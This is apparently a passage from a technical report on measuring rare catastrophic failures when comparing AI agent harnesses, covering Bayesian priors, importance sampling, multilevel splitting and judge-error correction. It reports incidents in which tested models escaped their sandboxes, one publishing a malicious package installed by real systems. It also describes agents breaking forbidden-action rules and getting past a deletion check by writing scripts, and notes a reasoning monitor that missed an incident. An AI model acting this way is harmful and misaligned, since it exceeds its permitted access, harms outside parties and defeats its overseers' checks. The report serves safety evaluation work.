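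Another shortcut is to multiply the miss rates of separate safeguards. If a check and a separate monitor each miss 1% of dangerous commands, together they miss only 1 in 10,000, provided they fail independently. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can confirm independence by experiment at such low rates. Anthropic found a clear example of dependence when it tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, after reading the model's reasoning, it made the same mistake as the model and concluded that the environment was simulated.

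*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) is the other standard reference for this limit. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood later called the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". The safety standard IEC 61508 also acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability through statistical testing is difficult, although it highly recommends such testing for the most critical software, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

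Agent developers can run thousands of agents at once, whereas Butler and Finelli assumed that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies of an aircraft system to be tested at once. Thirty thousand clean runs, enough to claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, is realistic for short tasks but much harder for tasks like those in Anthropic's incidents, where each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Claiming a rate below one in a billion would take 3 billion clean runs, which is impractical even for short tasks.

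### What prior evidence can add

Bayesians reply that a team usually already knows how the harness works, how similar harnesses have behaved and what the agent has done in live use. A prior distribution can include this knowledge, so the test only has to add to it.

The usual prior for a failure rate p is a beta distribution. The density of Beta(1, b) is proportional to (1 − p)^(b − 1), which is also the likelihood of b − 1 clean runs, so this prior acts like b − 1 earlier clean runs. After n more clean runs, the distribution is Beta(1, b + n), and there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below about 3/(b + n).

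| Prior evidence, as equivalent clean runs | 95% upper limit before the test | After 1,200 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (flat prior) | 95% | 0.25% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.0096% |

With a flat prior, the Bayesian limit matches the rule of three. In the bottom row, the team can claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, but almost all of the support for that claim comes from the prior, because the test lowered the limit by only 4%.

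The team then has to decide whether the prior deserves that weight. Suppose the 30,000 clean runs are harness A's live record, and B is the same apart from one check. Ignoring the record entirely would be odd when the harnesses are so similar. But the team wants to know the effect of that check, and if the check has opened a new route to catastrophe, no amount of experience with A would have revealed it. The team might count A's record at a tenth of its size, as in the middle row, but it has no data from which to derive that fraction.

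A flat prior isn't a neutral alternative, because before any test it implies a 50% chance that the agent will fail on its first run. After 1,200 clean runs, it still gives only a 50% chance that the next 1,200 will be clean, and an 11% chance that the next 10,000 will be. Most developers would consider these predictions too pessimistic, but the 1,200 runs alone aren't enough to establish that they are.

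Some harness changes may make a failure impossible, which supports a different kind of prior. For example, an agent with no permission to write to the customer database should be unable to delete it. Suppose the team gives a 50% chance that the failure is impossible, and otherwise expects a failure rate of 0.1%. After 1,200 clean runs, the probability that it is impossible rises to 77%. This result depends on the team's guess at the failure rate. If the guess is 0.01% instead, the probability rises only to 53%.

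Anthropic's incidents show how arguments of this kind can fail. Before July, anyone who asked how likely its models were to attack a real company during these tests would have heard that the models had no internet access. That claim would have justified a prior very close to zero, but it was false. A prior based on design is more credible if someone has checked the design directly. A few hours spent trying to open a connection that should be closed may reveal more about the risk than thousands of ordinary runs. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision.

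If the team uses the same prior for both harnesses and both have 1,200 clean runs, the probability that B is safer is exactly 50%. Any preference for B has to come from evidence outside the test, which the team can include by using different priors.

### Near misses as a substitute

A team that can't observe enough catastrophes might count a more common event that precedes them, such as an attempt to connect to a forbidden address. Anthropic found precursors like this in August, when it searched recent tests inside its own systems. Models had exploited various flaws in how their sandboxes were set up, but none had compromised anything outside. If a precursor is 200 times as common as the catastrophe, a team needs only about a two-hundredth as many runs to detect a halving of the precursor's rate as to detect a halving of the catastrophe's.

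If every catastrophe begins with the precursor, then

catastrophic failure rate = precursor rate × share of precursors that end in catastrophe

A fall in the precursor rate reduces catastrophes by the same proportion only if the share of precursors that become catastrophes stays the same, and a harness change can easily alter that share. In the earlier example, harness B cut ordinary failures from 8% to 5% but raised catastrophes from 0.01% to 0.05%. If each catastrophe started as an ordinary failure, the share of failures that became catastrophes rose from 1 in 800 to 1 in 100.

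Conversely, closing the internet connection would prevent every attack on an outside company, even if the agent tried to connect more often than before because its attempts kept failing. A precursor count should also leave out steps that the agent can reach under only one harness. Anthropic's new classifier for evaluations ends a run as soon as it detects an escape attempt, so the transcript doesn't show what the agent would have done next. Runs with and without the classifier can therefore be compared only up to and including the attempt.

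What an agent says is a less reliable precursor of failure than what it does. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic later added evidence that the internet was real and restarted the model from the point where it was about to commit to this plan. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. A team that used acknowledgement as its measure of safety would have wrongly concluded that the change made the model much safer.

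Timing can also mislead. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, and 40% of the time if three turns had passed. A test that looked only at the next action would make the reminder look much more effective than it would be over a long run such as the incident, which lasted nearly 1,900 actions. These experiments all restart one transcript, so the percentages don't describe Mythos 5 in general.

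There is some evidence that behavioural precursors track severe failures. Mythos 5 did unusually badly on Anthropic's tests of biased reasoning, recklessness and willingness to probe boundaries, and it was the most willing to do serious harm in the simulated version of its incident. But Anthropic chose to focus on these behaviours because of the incidents, and the comparison is between models, not harnesses. Anthropic had also seen and publicly reported milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness before the incidents, but its pre-release audits gave no warning of anything this severe.

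The best precursor is an action that every known route to the catastrophe must include and that the team can record in the same way under both versions. The team should also record the steps that follow it, if possible. In the running example, it could count attempts to delete files outside the project folder, then how many of those would have removed a whole directory, and then how many took effect. If B halves the attempts but a larger share of the remaining ones target whole directories, the team has reason to doubt that catastrophes fell. If attempts fall and the shares at the later steps hold steady, the team can reasonably expect fewer catastrophes, at least by the routes it thought to record.

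## Estimating rare failure rates with targeted sampling

Catastrophic failures are so rare in the running example that nearly every run ends safely and adds very little to the estimate. A team can learn more from the same number of runs by making failures more likely and then correcting the estimate for that change.

### Running risky scenarios more often

The simplest way to do this is stratified sampling, which needs no access to the model's workings. The team sorts its scenarios into groups, runs the dangerous groups more often than live use would, and weights the results back:

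failure rate = Σ (group's share of live runs × failure rate in group)

Suppose that harness A has a catastrophe in 1 in 10,000 live runs, and that all of them happen in tasks that involve deleting files in bulk, which make up 1% of live tasks. The catastrophe rate within those tasks is then 1 in 100. Estimating the overall rate directly, with a standard error one tenth the size of the rate, takes about a million ordinary runs. Estimating the rate within bulk-deletion tasks to the same relative precision takes about 9,900 runs of those tasks, and multiplying the result by 0.01 gives the overall rate.

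This hundredfold saving relies on two assumptions. The team assumes that bulk deletion makes up 1% of live tasks, and if the share is 2%, the true rate is twice the estimate. The team also assumes that the other 99% of tasks never end in catastrophe. Even 3,000 runs of those tasks without a catastrophe would not rule out a rate of 0.1%, which is ten times the whole estimate.

For a fixed number of runs, the error is smallest when each group's share of the runs is proportional to w√(p(1 − p)), where w is its share of live use and p is its failure rate. If routine tasks fail catastrophically once in 100,000 runs, they should get about three-quarters of the runs, and stratified sampling reduces the number of runs needed about sixfold instead of a hundredfold. So stratified sampling works best when the team has good reason to think the danger is confined to a small group of tasks.

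### Importance sampling

Importance sampling changes the agent instead of the mix of scenarios. The team runs a substitute, usually a version of the same model altered to fail more often, and corrects for the alteration:

1. Run the substitute n times and find the failures.
2. For each failing run x, calculate p(x), the probability that the real agent would produce exactly that run, and q(x), the probability that the substitute would.
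3. Give the failure a weight of p(x)/q(x), add up the weights and divide by n.

A failure that the substitute makes 2,000 times more likely therefore counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the substitute fails in 20% of runs, and every failure has this same weight of 1/2,000, or 0.0005. In 400 runs the team would expect 80 failures, which gives an estimate of 80 × 0.0005 / 400 = 0.0001, the true rate.

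To estimate a failure rate p with a relative error of ε, plain sampling takes (1 − p)/(pε²) runs. For a rate of 1 in 10,000 and an error of 10%, that is about a million runs. The substitute in this example has a failure rate r of 0.2, so it takes (1 − r)/(rε²) = 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.01) = 400 runs for the same error.

Equal weights are the ideal case. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into a part that comes from the substitute failing too seldom and a part that comes from unequal weights. Their formula implies that

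runs needed = (1 − r + v) / (rε²)

where v is the variance of the weights among failures, divided by the square of their average. If the weights have a standard deviation three times their average, v is 9 and the team needs 4,900 runs instead of 400.

### Why weights become unstable over long transcripts

The weight of a run is a product with one ratio for every token:

p(x)/q(x) = Π p(token | everything before it) / q(token | everything before it)

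Small differences between the real model and the substitute therefore multiply. Suppose each token's ratio is typically about 5% above or below its average, independently of the others, and the substitute again fails in 20% of runs. Each token then adds 0.0025 to the variance of the weight's logarithm, and v is e^(0.0025 × tokens) − 1.

| Tokens the model writes in a run | Runs needed for a 10% error |
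|---|---|
| 50 | about 470 |
| 1,000 | about 6,000 |
| 3,000 | about 900,000 |
| 10,000 | about 36 trillion |

This substitute is worse than plain sampling beyond roughly 3,000 tokens, and agents' transcripts are often many thousands of tokens long. Tool results don't add to the problem if the tools respond to the same commands in the same way for both models, because the probabilities of those results cancel.

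*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) limits this problem by blending the substitute with the real model and by switching back to the real model after the first few tokens. Every ratio after the switch is 1. A team testing an agent might similarly use a substitute for only a few critical steps, but it would have to know in advance which steps matter.

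### Results on short outputs

Angell and colleagues tested five open chat models on 313 harmful requests, first sampling 10,000 replies to each request. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when asked once at temperature 0, but it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them over 10,000 random samples. Two of the models also switched order after about 1,000 samples per request, so a test with too few samples can rank two systems wrongly.

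Importance sampling generally matched these counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, including for rates near 1 in 10,000. But at that rate 10,000 replies contain only one failure on average, so the counts are a weak check on the rarest estimates. Some published estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request, have nothing to check them against.

The rates were also very sensitive to wording. Rewriting one request, with no attempt to trick the model, raised the estimated rate for Microsoft's Phi-4 from about 1 in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the rates for similar prompts, and a harness change that rewords the system prompt might raise or lower rates a lot.

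Yang and colleagues trained substitutes for two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, and estimated the probabilities of 319 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, in outputs of up to 50 tokens. Most of the events were the appearance of a chosen token, because its true probability can be calculated accurately in another way. For the rarer of these events, with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, about 1,100 samples of 50 tokens were enough to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million samples. The saving was about 950-fold after accounting for training the substitute.

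The method didn't save compute for more common events. When three tokens had to appear in a set order, with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, it used more than twice as much compute as plain sampling, including training. An error of up to tenfold is also far too large for most harness comparisons.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, come closest to comparing two versions of a system. They estimated how often Qwen3-8B wrote insecure code at earlier and later stages of training meant to prevent it. In one test, the model had to compare two secret tokens without the time taken revealing anything about them. About 2,000 runs of each version typically produced no failures, and telling the two rates apart by plain sampling took a few hundred thousand runs.

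The substitute model uses the difference between the two versions. In the secret-token test, one batch of 1,024 substitute runs contained 124 failures, which can be used to estimate both versions' failure rates in two ways. The first is importance sampling. The second relies on the logarithm of the failure rate rising roughly in a straight line, within a certain range, as the alteration gets stronger. This method calculates the line's slope from the failures' token probabilities, then follows the line back to the real models. Of 41 rates estimated this second way, some as low as a few in 100,000, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count.

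### Splitting a failure into stages

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If every failure has to pass through the same stages, then

P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × P(stage 3 | stage 2) × …

A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 might consist of four stages, each with a probability of 1 in 10. In the running example, the agent might look outside the project folder, prepare to delete something there, choose a whole directory and then carry out the deletion. The team runs the agent until some runs reach the first stage, saves the transcript and the machine's state at that point, and starts many new runs from the saved copies. It repeats this at each stage, then multiplies the four fractions of runs that reached each stage from the one before.

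With N attempts at each stage, the four relative variances add up to 4 × 0.9/(0.1 × N) = 36/N. A 10% error therefore takes 3,600 attempts per stage, or 14,400 in total, compared with a million plain runs. The 14,400 figure is optimistic, because continuations from the same saved copy are correlated. Every step comes from the real agent, so the team doesn't need token probabilities, but it does need to copy the agent's whole environment, including any databases and accounts the agent has changed.

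The main risk is a failure that skips a stage. An agent that wipes a directory with a script, as in the earlier example, may never appear to prepare a deletion, so the team would abandon that run because it looked safe.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to the internal activations of tiny models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a given token the model's top choice, for probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often found no such input and estimated zero. When scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better than the strongest earlier method on two of the three models and about as well on the other. When scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily, the earlier method could score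 better because it tended to overestimate.

Parulekar and Liu suggest that cautious safety auditors may prefer a method that overestimates the failure rate. That makes sense for deciding whether a single system is safe enough, but not for comparing two harnesses, A and B, because overestimating A's failure rate makes B look safer relative to A than it is.

### Weighted ensembles

Weighted-ensemble sampling is similar but also continues some runs that seem safe. Suppose a team starts 100 runs, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses them partway. Two look risky and 98 look safe. The team then continues with 50 runs drawn from each group, copying the risky ones to reach 50. The 50 risky runs share their group's total weight of 0.02, so each has a weight of 0.0004. The 50 safe runs share 0.98, so each has 0.0196. The team can repeat this several times before the runs finish. The estimated failure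 rate is the total weight of the runs that end in failure.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proves that the estimate is correct on average however the team groups the runs. Poor grouping makes it noisier. The paper also estimates how often TinyStories-33M, a very small story-writing model, continued a particular opening into a toxic story. Grouping stories by the model's internal state early on and by a toxicity score later needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout needed about 2.6 times as many as plain sampling, probably because it is hard to predict how a story will end from its first few words.

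Even the best version gave noisy estimates. Separate estimates from 14,336 samples each had a standard deviation of 2 in 100,000, larger than the reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000. The reference rate was also uncertain, since it came from only about 13 toxic stories in a million.

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, using 1,024 samples per estimate. Their method was more accurate than Angell and colleagues' method on all three types of request in the main results. But two of the types had true rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, high enough that 1,024 plain samples would have been about as accurate. The advantage was clearer for the third type, which had a true rate of 0.25%.

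### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

The methods so far estimate how often a system fails on a given prompt or mix of scenarios. In live use, the system may also receive prompts far more dangerous than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how dangerous the worst of these prompts will be.

They begin with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Many prompts that seem harmless have a small but non-zero probability. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and look at the share S of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that for the highest scores

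log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they set S to 1/n, solve for the score ψ and convert it back to a probability.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −log p by a constant factor. Suppose the most dangerous 1% of prompts each fail with a probability of at least 1 in 10⁶, and the most dangerous 0.1% with a probability of at least 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. It should fall by a third again with each further tenfold step, to 2.67 for the top 0.01% and 1.78 for the top 0.001%. So a team that tested 1,000 prompts and found that none fails more than about once in 10,000 replies would forecast that the worst of 100,000 prompts fails about 1.7% of the time.

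Jones and colleagues tested their method on several Claude models with prompts asking about 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the prompt-set sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% of forecasts were too low. To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than of any harmful reply.

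They also varied the system prompt, which is part of the harness. They generated 100,000 system prompts for different jobs and personalities and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the misaligned answer to two-option questions on topics such as avoiding shutdown. Forecasts for the worst system prompt, made from a smaller test, were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the smaller test had pushed the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%.

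The forecasts assume that live prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but attackers who adapt to the model will violate this assumption. The forecasts also depend on only ten prompts, so a different test set could give a noticeably different fitted line.

### What each method needs

None of the six papers tested an agent that uses tools.

| Method | Access needed | What the tests covered |
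|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | Single replies from chat models |
| Importance sampling (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights | Text of up to 50 tokens |
| Importance sampling and extrapolation (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities from two versions of a model | Short pieces of code |
| Splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | Internal activations | Single tokens |
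| Weighted ensembles (Liu and colleagues) | Internal activations, for the best versions | Short stories and single replies |
| Forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | Repeated samples; token probabilities make it cheaper | Single replies and two-option questions |

A team that rents a model from its developer often can't see all the token probabilities, let alone the internal activations. It can still use stratified sampling. If it can judge from the transcript how close a run is to failure, it can also use splitting or weighted ensembles. It can forecast from repeated samples too, but repeating long agent runs hundreds of times per scenario would be expensive.

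### Comparing two harnesses

A substitute that works well for harness A can be badly wrong for harness B. In the earlier example, the catastrophic failure rate is 0.01% under A and 0.05% under B. Suppose all of A's catastrophes are direct deletions, and B's check stops four out of five of them, leaving a rate of 0.002%. The other 0.048% under B comes from a new route, in which the agent gets past the check by writing a script.

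The team tunes its substitute to A's failures, so the substitute often makes direct deletions but writes a destructive script only once in 100,000 runs. In about 249 of every 250 batches of 400 runs, the team would therefore see only direct deletions. It would put B's rate at about 0.002% and conclude that B is five times safer than A, when B is actually five times more dangerous. In the remaining batch, the single script would have a weight of 0.00048/0.00001 = 48 and push the estimate to about 12%. The estimates would average out to B's true rate over many batches, but no single batch would give an estimate close to it.

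Reichherzer and colleagues published a real example of this problem. In one coding task, additional training cut the failure rate about 32-fold, from 0.39% to 0.012%. None of the later version's known failures matched any program the substitute had written. Importance sampling estimated the later version's failure rate at 1.3% of its true value and slightly overestimated the earlier version's, so anyone relying on it would have reported an improvement of about 3,300-fold.

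The confidence interval ran from 0.8% to 2% of the true rate, so it gave no indication that the estimate was far too low. Statisticians often check importance weights by calculating the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which falls towards 1 when a few failures have most of the weight. A low value reliably indicates a problem, but the estimate can still be wrong when the value is high. Yang and colleagues point out that the weights of failures the substitute has found can't show whether it has missed others.

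Several other checks have a better chance of revealing the problem:

- **Build a second substitute under B.** The team should look for failures under B from scratch and estimate both harnesses' rates with both substitutes. If the two substitutes disagree about B, at least one is missing something. The substitute also has to run inside B itself, since replaying old transcripts from A isn't enough.
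- **Score known failures.** If the team has any real failure under B, from live use or from people trying to break the system, it can calculate that transcript's probability under both the real agent and the substitute. If the substitute makes the failure less likely than the real agent does, it isn't covering that route.
- **Estimate a rate that is already known.** Plain sampling put ordinary failures at 8% under A and 5% under B. A targeted method that can't reproduce those rates shouldn't be trusted with rarer ones, although passing this test doesn't show that it covers the catastrophes.
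- **Use a method with different assumptions.** In the coding task above, extrapolation gave a rate for the later version about 100 times higher than importance sampling did, and only 1.3 times the true rate. Agreement is weaker evidence. For another task, both estimates were far too low, at 12% and 4% of the true rate.

Reusing the same runs to look for a kind of failure that nobody had listed can also mislead. Liu and colleagues tuned two substitutes to highly toxic stories, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the samples. At the lowest threshold, the estimates from these samples were about 60% too low, while those from the best weighted ensembles were within about 2%. A weighted ensemble draws every run from the real agent, so it can still find a new kind of failure, even if its grouping samples that route too rarely.

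Even a method that misses nothing may not be precise enough. If the estimates for A and B can each be wrong by a factor of three, their ratio can be wrong by a factor of nine, which could hide the fivefold increase in the example. Forecasts can also be imprecise. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to predict which of two models would write the more effective attack prompts on a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the true results differed by more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

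The team should therefore save part of its budget for plain runs of B. If the true catastrophic rate is 0.05%, 6,000 plain runs have a 95% chance of including at least one catastrophe. Six thousand runs are too few to measure the rate well, but a single destructive script would show that the substitute had missed a route, and the team could then build a new substitute that covers that route.

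## Labelling transcripts and correcting for judge errors

Every comparison so far assumes the team knows which runs failed. In practice, someone has to label the transcripts, and labelling errors can hide a real difference between two harnesses or create a false one.

### Checks, judges and readers

An environment check tests the state the agent left behind, for example whether a file outside the project folder is missing. It takes few resources to run and is rarely wrong, but it catches only the failures that someone wrote a check for. A judge, meaning a model or person that labels transcripts, can also recognise failures that leave no trace in the environment. Most teams use a model as the judge and have people check a sample of its labels.

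Judge sensitivity is the share of true failures that the judge flags, and the judge false-positive rate is the share of safe runs that it wrongly flags.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) used all three kinds of labelling. It tested eight models on 30 hacking tasks in which the only way to find a hidden piece of text was to do something the instructions forbade. An agent that handed in the text had therefore broken the rules, which happened in 227 of 1,440 runs. A model judge read the other 1,213 transcripts and flagged 331 more violations. In 46 of these, the agent had found the text but never handed it in. In the other 285, it had broken the rules without finding the text, so searching the transcripts for the text would have missed them.

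An expert read 50 of the 331 flagged transcripts and 50 of the 882 unflagged ones, and confirmed violations in 36 of the flagged transcripts and none of the unflagged ones. Caldwell and colleagues report this as a sensitivity of 100%, but by the rule of three, finding no violations in 50 transcripts is still consistent with violations in up to about 6% of all unflagged transcripts. At that rate, the judge would have missed about 50 violations, and its sensitivity would be only about 82%.

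Some of a judge's measured error comes from unclear cases, on which people also disagree. Five annotators labelled 100 earlier transcripts and were unanimous on 68, and the judge agreed with them on 67 of those. Measured against the majority vote, the judge had nine false positives, and eight of these were transcripts that one or two annotators had also flagged.

The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports simulations based on human ratings of toxicity, offensiveness and chatbot safety. The usual one to five raters per example were often too few to compare models repeatably, and capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten raters. If only the majority label matters, however, it is better to rate more examples with a few people each. This approach probably suits the running example, since whether an agent deleted a file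 without permission is less a matter of opinion than whether a comment is offensive. The team could have several people label a small shared set to measure disagreement, and one person label each remaining transcript.

### Hiding the harness from the judge

If a transcript reveals that it comes from the new, supposedly safer harness, the judge may rate ambiguous steps more leniently. The team should remove the harness names, shuffle A's and B's transcripts together, and use the same judge and instructions for both. Caldwell and colleagues hid the model's identity from both the judge and the expert who checked it.

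A harness is harder to hide from the judge than a model's name, because B's check leaves messages in the transcript saying that it blocked a command. The team can replace these with a neutral note that the command did not run. It can't just delete them, because the judge has to know whether the command took effect.

### What ordinary judge error does

Suppose the team is counting a rarer kind of failure, with true rates of 2% under harness A and 1% under harness B. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% under both. These numbers are again illustrative. The rate that the team observes is

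observed rate = failure rate × sensitivity + (1 − failure rate) × false-positive rate

| | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 2% | 1% |
| Failures that the judge flags, as a share of all runs | 1.80% | 0.90% |
| Safe runs that the judge flags, as a share of all runs | 1.96% | 1.98% |
| Observed rate | 3.76% | 2.88% |
| Share of flags that are real | 48% | 31% |

A has 49 safe runs for every failure, so even with a false-positive rate of 2%, false flags outnumber real ones. B halves the failure rate, but the observed rate falls by less than a quarter. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the team needs about 6,500 independent runs per harness, instead of the 2,300 it would need with perfect labels.

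### Correcting the rates

Solving the equation for the failure rate gives

failure rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For harness A this is (0.0376 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.02, and for harness B it is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, which are the true rates. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Caldwell and colleagues used it, which lowered their estimate of how often Claude Opus 4.8 broke the rules from 30% to about 23%.

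The team doesn't know the judge's error rates exactly. It has to estimate them from a calibration set, a group of transcripts that people have also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that allows for this. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁) / (s − f)

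Here p is the observed failure rate in n runs and θ is the corrected rate. The judge's false-positive rate f is estimated from m₀ safe transcripts, and its sensitivity s is estimated from m₁ failures. Because the whole expression is divided by s − f, a poor judge makes the interval much wider.

Suppose the team has 1,200 independent runs of harness A and a calibration set of 500 safe transcripts and 100 failures. If the team treats the judge's error rates as exact, the standard error is 0.62 percentage points and the 95% interval is 0.8%–3.2%. Allowing for the uncertainty in those rates raises the standard error to 0.94 points and widens the interval to 0.2%–3.8%.

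Nearly all runs are safe, so almost all of the extra width comes from the false-positive rate. By this formula, the best calibration set for these rates has about 23 safe transcripts for every failure. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot set, with perhaps ten transcripts of each kind, and using the results to choose the mix.

Using one calibration set for both harnesses gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, because the false-positive rate cancels out. The standard error is about 0.83 points with a shared set and 1.30 points with a separate set of 600 transcripts for each harness. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the runs differ from the calibration set, provided the judge's errors depend only on whether a run failed, but a harness change can easily break that condition.

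### Testing against a fixed limit

The team may also need to show that B's failure rate is below a fixed limit, whatever A's rate is. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this. As in a non-inferiority test, the null hypothesis is the unsafe case, here a failure rate at or above the limit. The test has four steps:

1. Estimate the judge's sensitivity s and false-positive rate f from a small set of human labels.
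2. Convert the limit L on failures into a limit on flags, f + (s − f) × L.
3. Lower that limit by 1.645 standard errors, allowing for chance in the judged runs and for uncertainty in s and f.
4. Accept the system as safe enough only if the judge's flag rate is below the lowered limit.

With the same judge, runs and calibration set as before, a 5% limit becomes a limit on the flag rate of 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.05 = 6.4%, which step 3 lowers to 4.9%. Both harnesses pass because their observed flag rates are 3.76% and 2.88%.

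Feng and colleagues tried the test on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot replies. It kept wrongful approvals at about the intended 5%. With a good judge, it approved safe systems more often than a test that used only the human labels, but with a poor judge it did worse. Prediction-powered inference, an established method that uses the judge's labels to make an estimate from human labels more precise, usually approved safe systems more often than Feng's test. No practical method did as well as Feng's test did when given the judge's exact error rates.

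A judge has to be very accurate to help with rare failures. Feng and colleagues give a condition for when a judge improves on human labels alone. If the true failure rate is 2% and the limit is 5%, a judge with 90% sensitivity needs a false-positive rate below about 0.5%. The judge in the example has a false-positive rate of 2%, so the team would do better to test the failure rate using only a random hand-labelled sample. If the failure rate were 20% and the limit 25%, the same judge would easily meet the condition.

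The guarantee is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The theorem allows some extra risk of wrongful approval, which shrinks as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues also say their approximations may be imprecise for rare failures. The test assumes independent runs, so a team whose scenarios come in families would need to use a larger standard error.

### When the judge's errors differ between harnesses

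Now suppose B's check prevents no failures, and both harnesses have a true failure rate of 2%. B's transcripts are longer because the agent retries blocked commands, and the judge's sensitivity on them is only 50%. The judge's false-positive rate is still 2%. B's observed failure rate is then 0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 2.96%, against 3.76% for A. B's observed rate is about a fifth lower than A's, even though their true rates are the same.

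Correcting both rates with A's calibration set makes this worse. A's corrected rate is 2.0% and B's is (0.0296 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 1.1%, so B appears to prevent almost half of A's failures. Running more scenarios doesn't help either, because with about 8,000 independent runs per harness, the team has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference that doesn't exist.

Some evidence suggests that judges do worse on long transcripts. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tested models that choose the better of two agent transcripts or score them one at a time. Their accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but fell sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than random guessing. They also often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of a long run if the earlier steps had gone well. An agent that tries several harmless commands before a destructive one would produce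 such a transcript.

A shared correction has also failed on real data, though the task was exam questions rather than agent safety. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges graded its answers much less accurately than Qwen's. One judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A shared correction increased that gap to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. Correcting each model separately gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which was too wide to show which model was better. A version of prediction-powered inference with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 13 to 15 points.

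Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates on each system and reporting how far they differ. A clear difference means the team shouldn't use the same correction for both systems, but finding no difference doesn't make a shared correction safe. On maths questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the judges' quality didn't differ significantly between the models, yet the shared correction still produced a significant false difference. Caldwell and colleagues applied one pair of error rates to all eight of their models, so their corrected rates could also show false differences.

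### How large the false difference can be

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, work out exactly how wrong a borrowed correction is once there are enough runs and calibration labels to remove chance error. They write the result for success rates, but it applies equally to failure rates:

bias = [θ × (s_B − s) + (1 − θ) × (f_B − f)] / (s − f)

Here θ is B's true failure rate, s_B and f_B are the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate on B's transcripts, and s and f are the borrowed values. In the example, the bias is 0.02 × (0.50 − 0.90) / 0.88 = −0.9 percentage points, so B's corrected rate was 1.1% instead of 2%. The ranking of two systems reverses if the difference between their biases is larger than the true difference between their failure rates and has the opposite sign.

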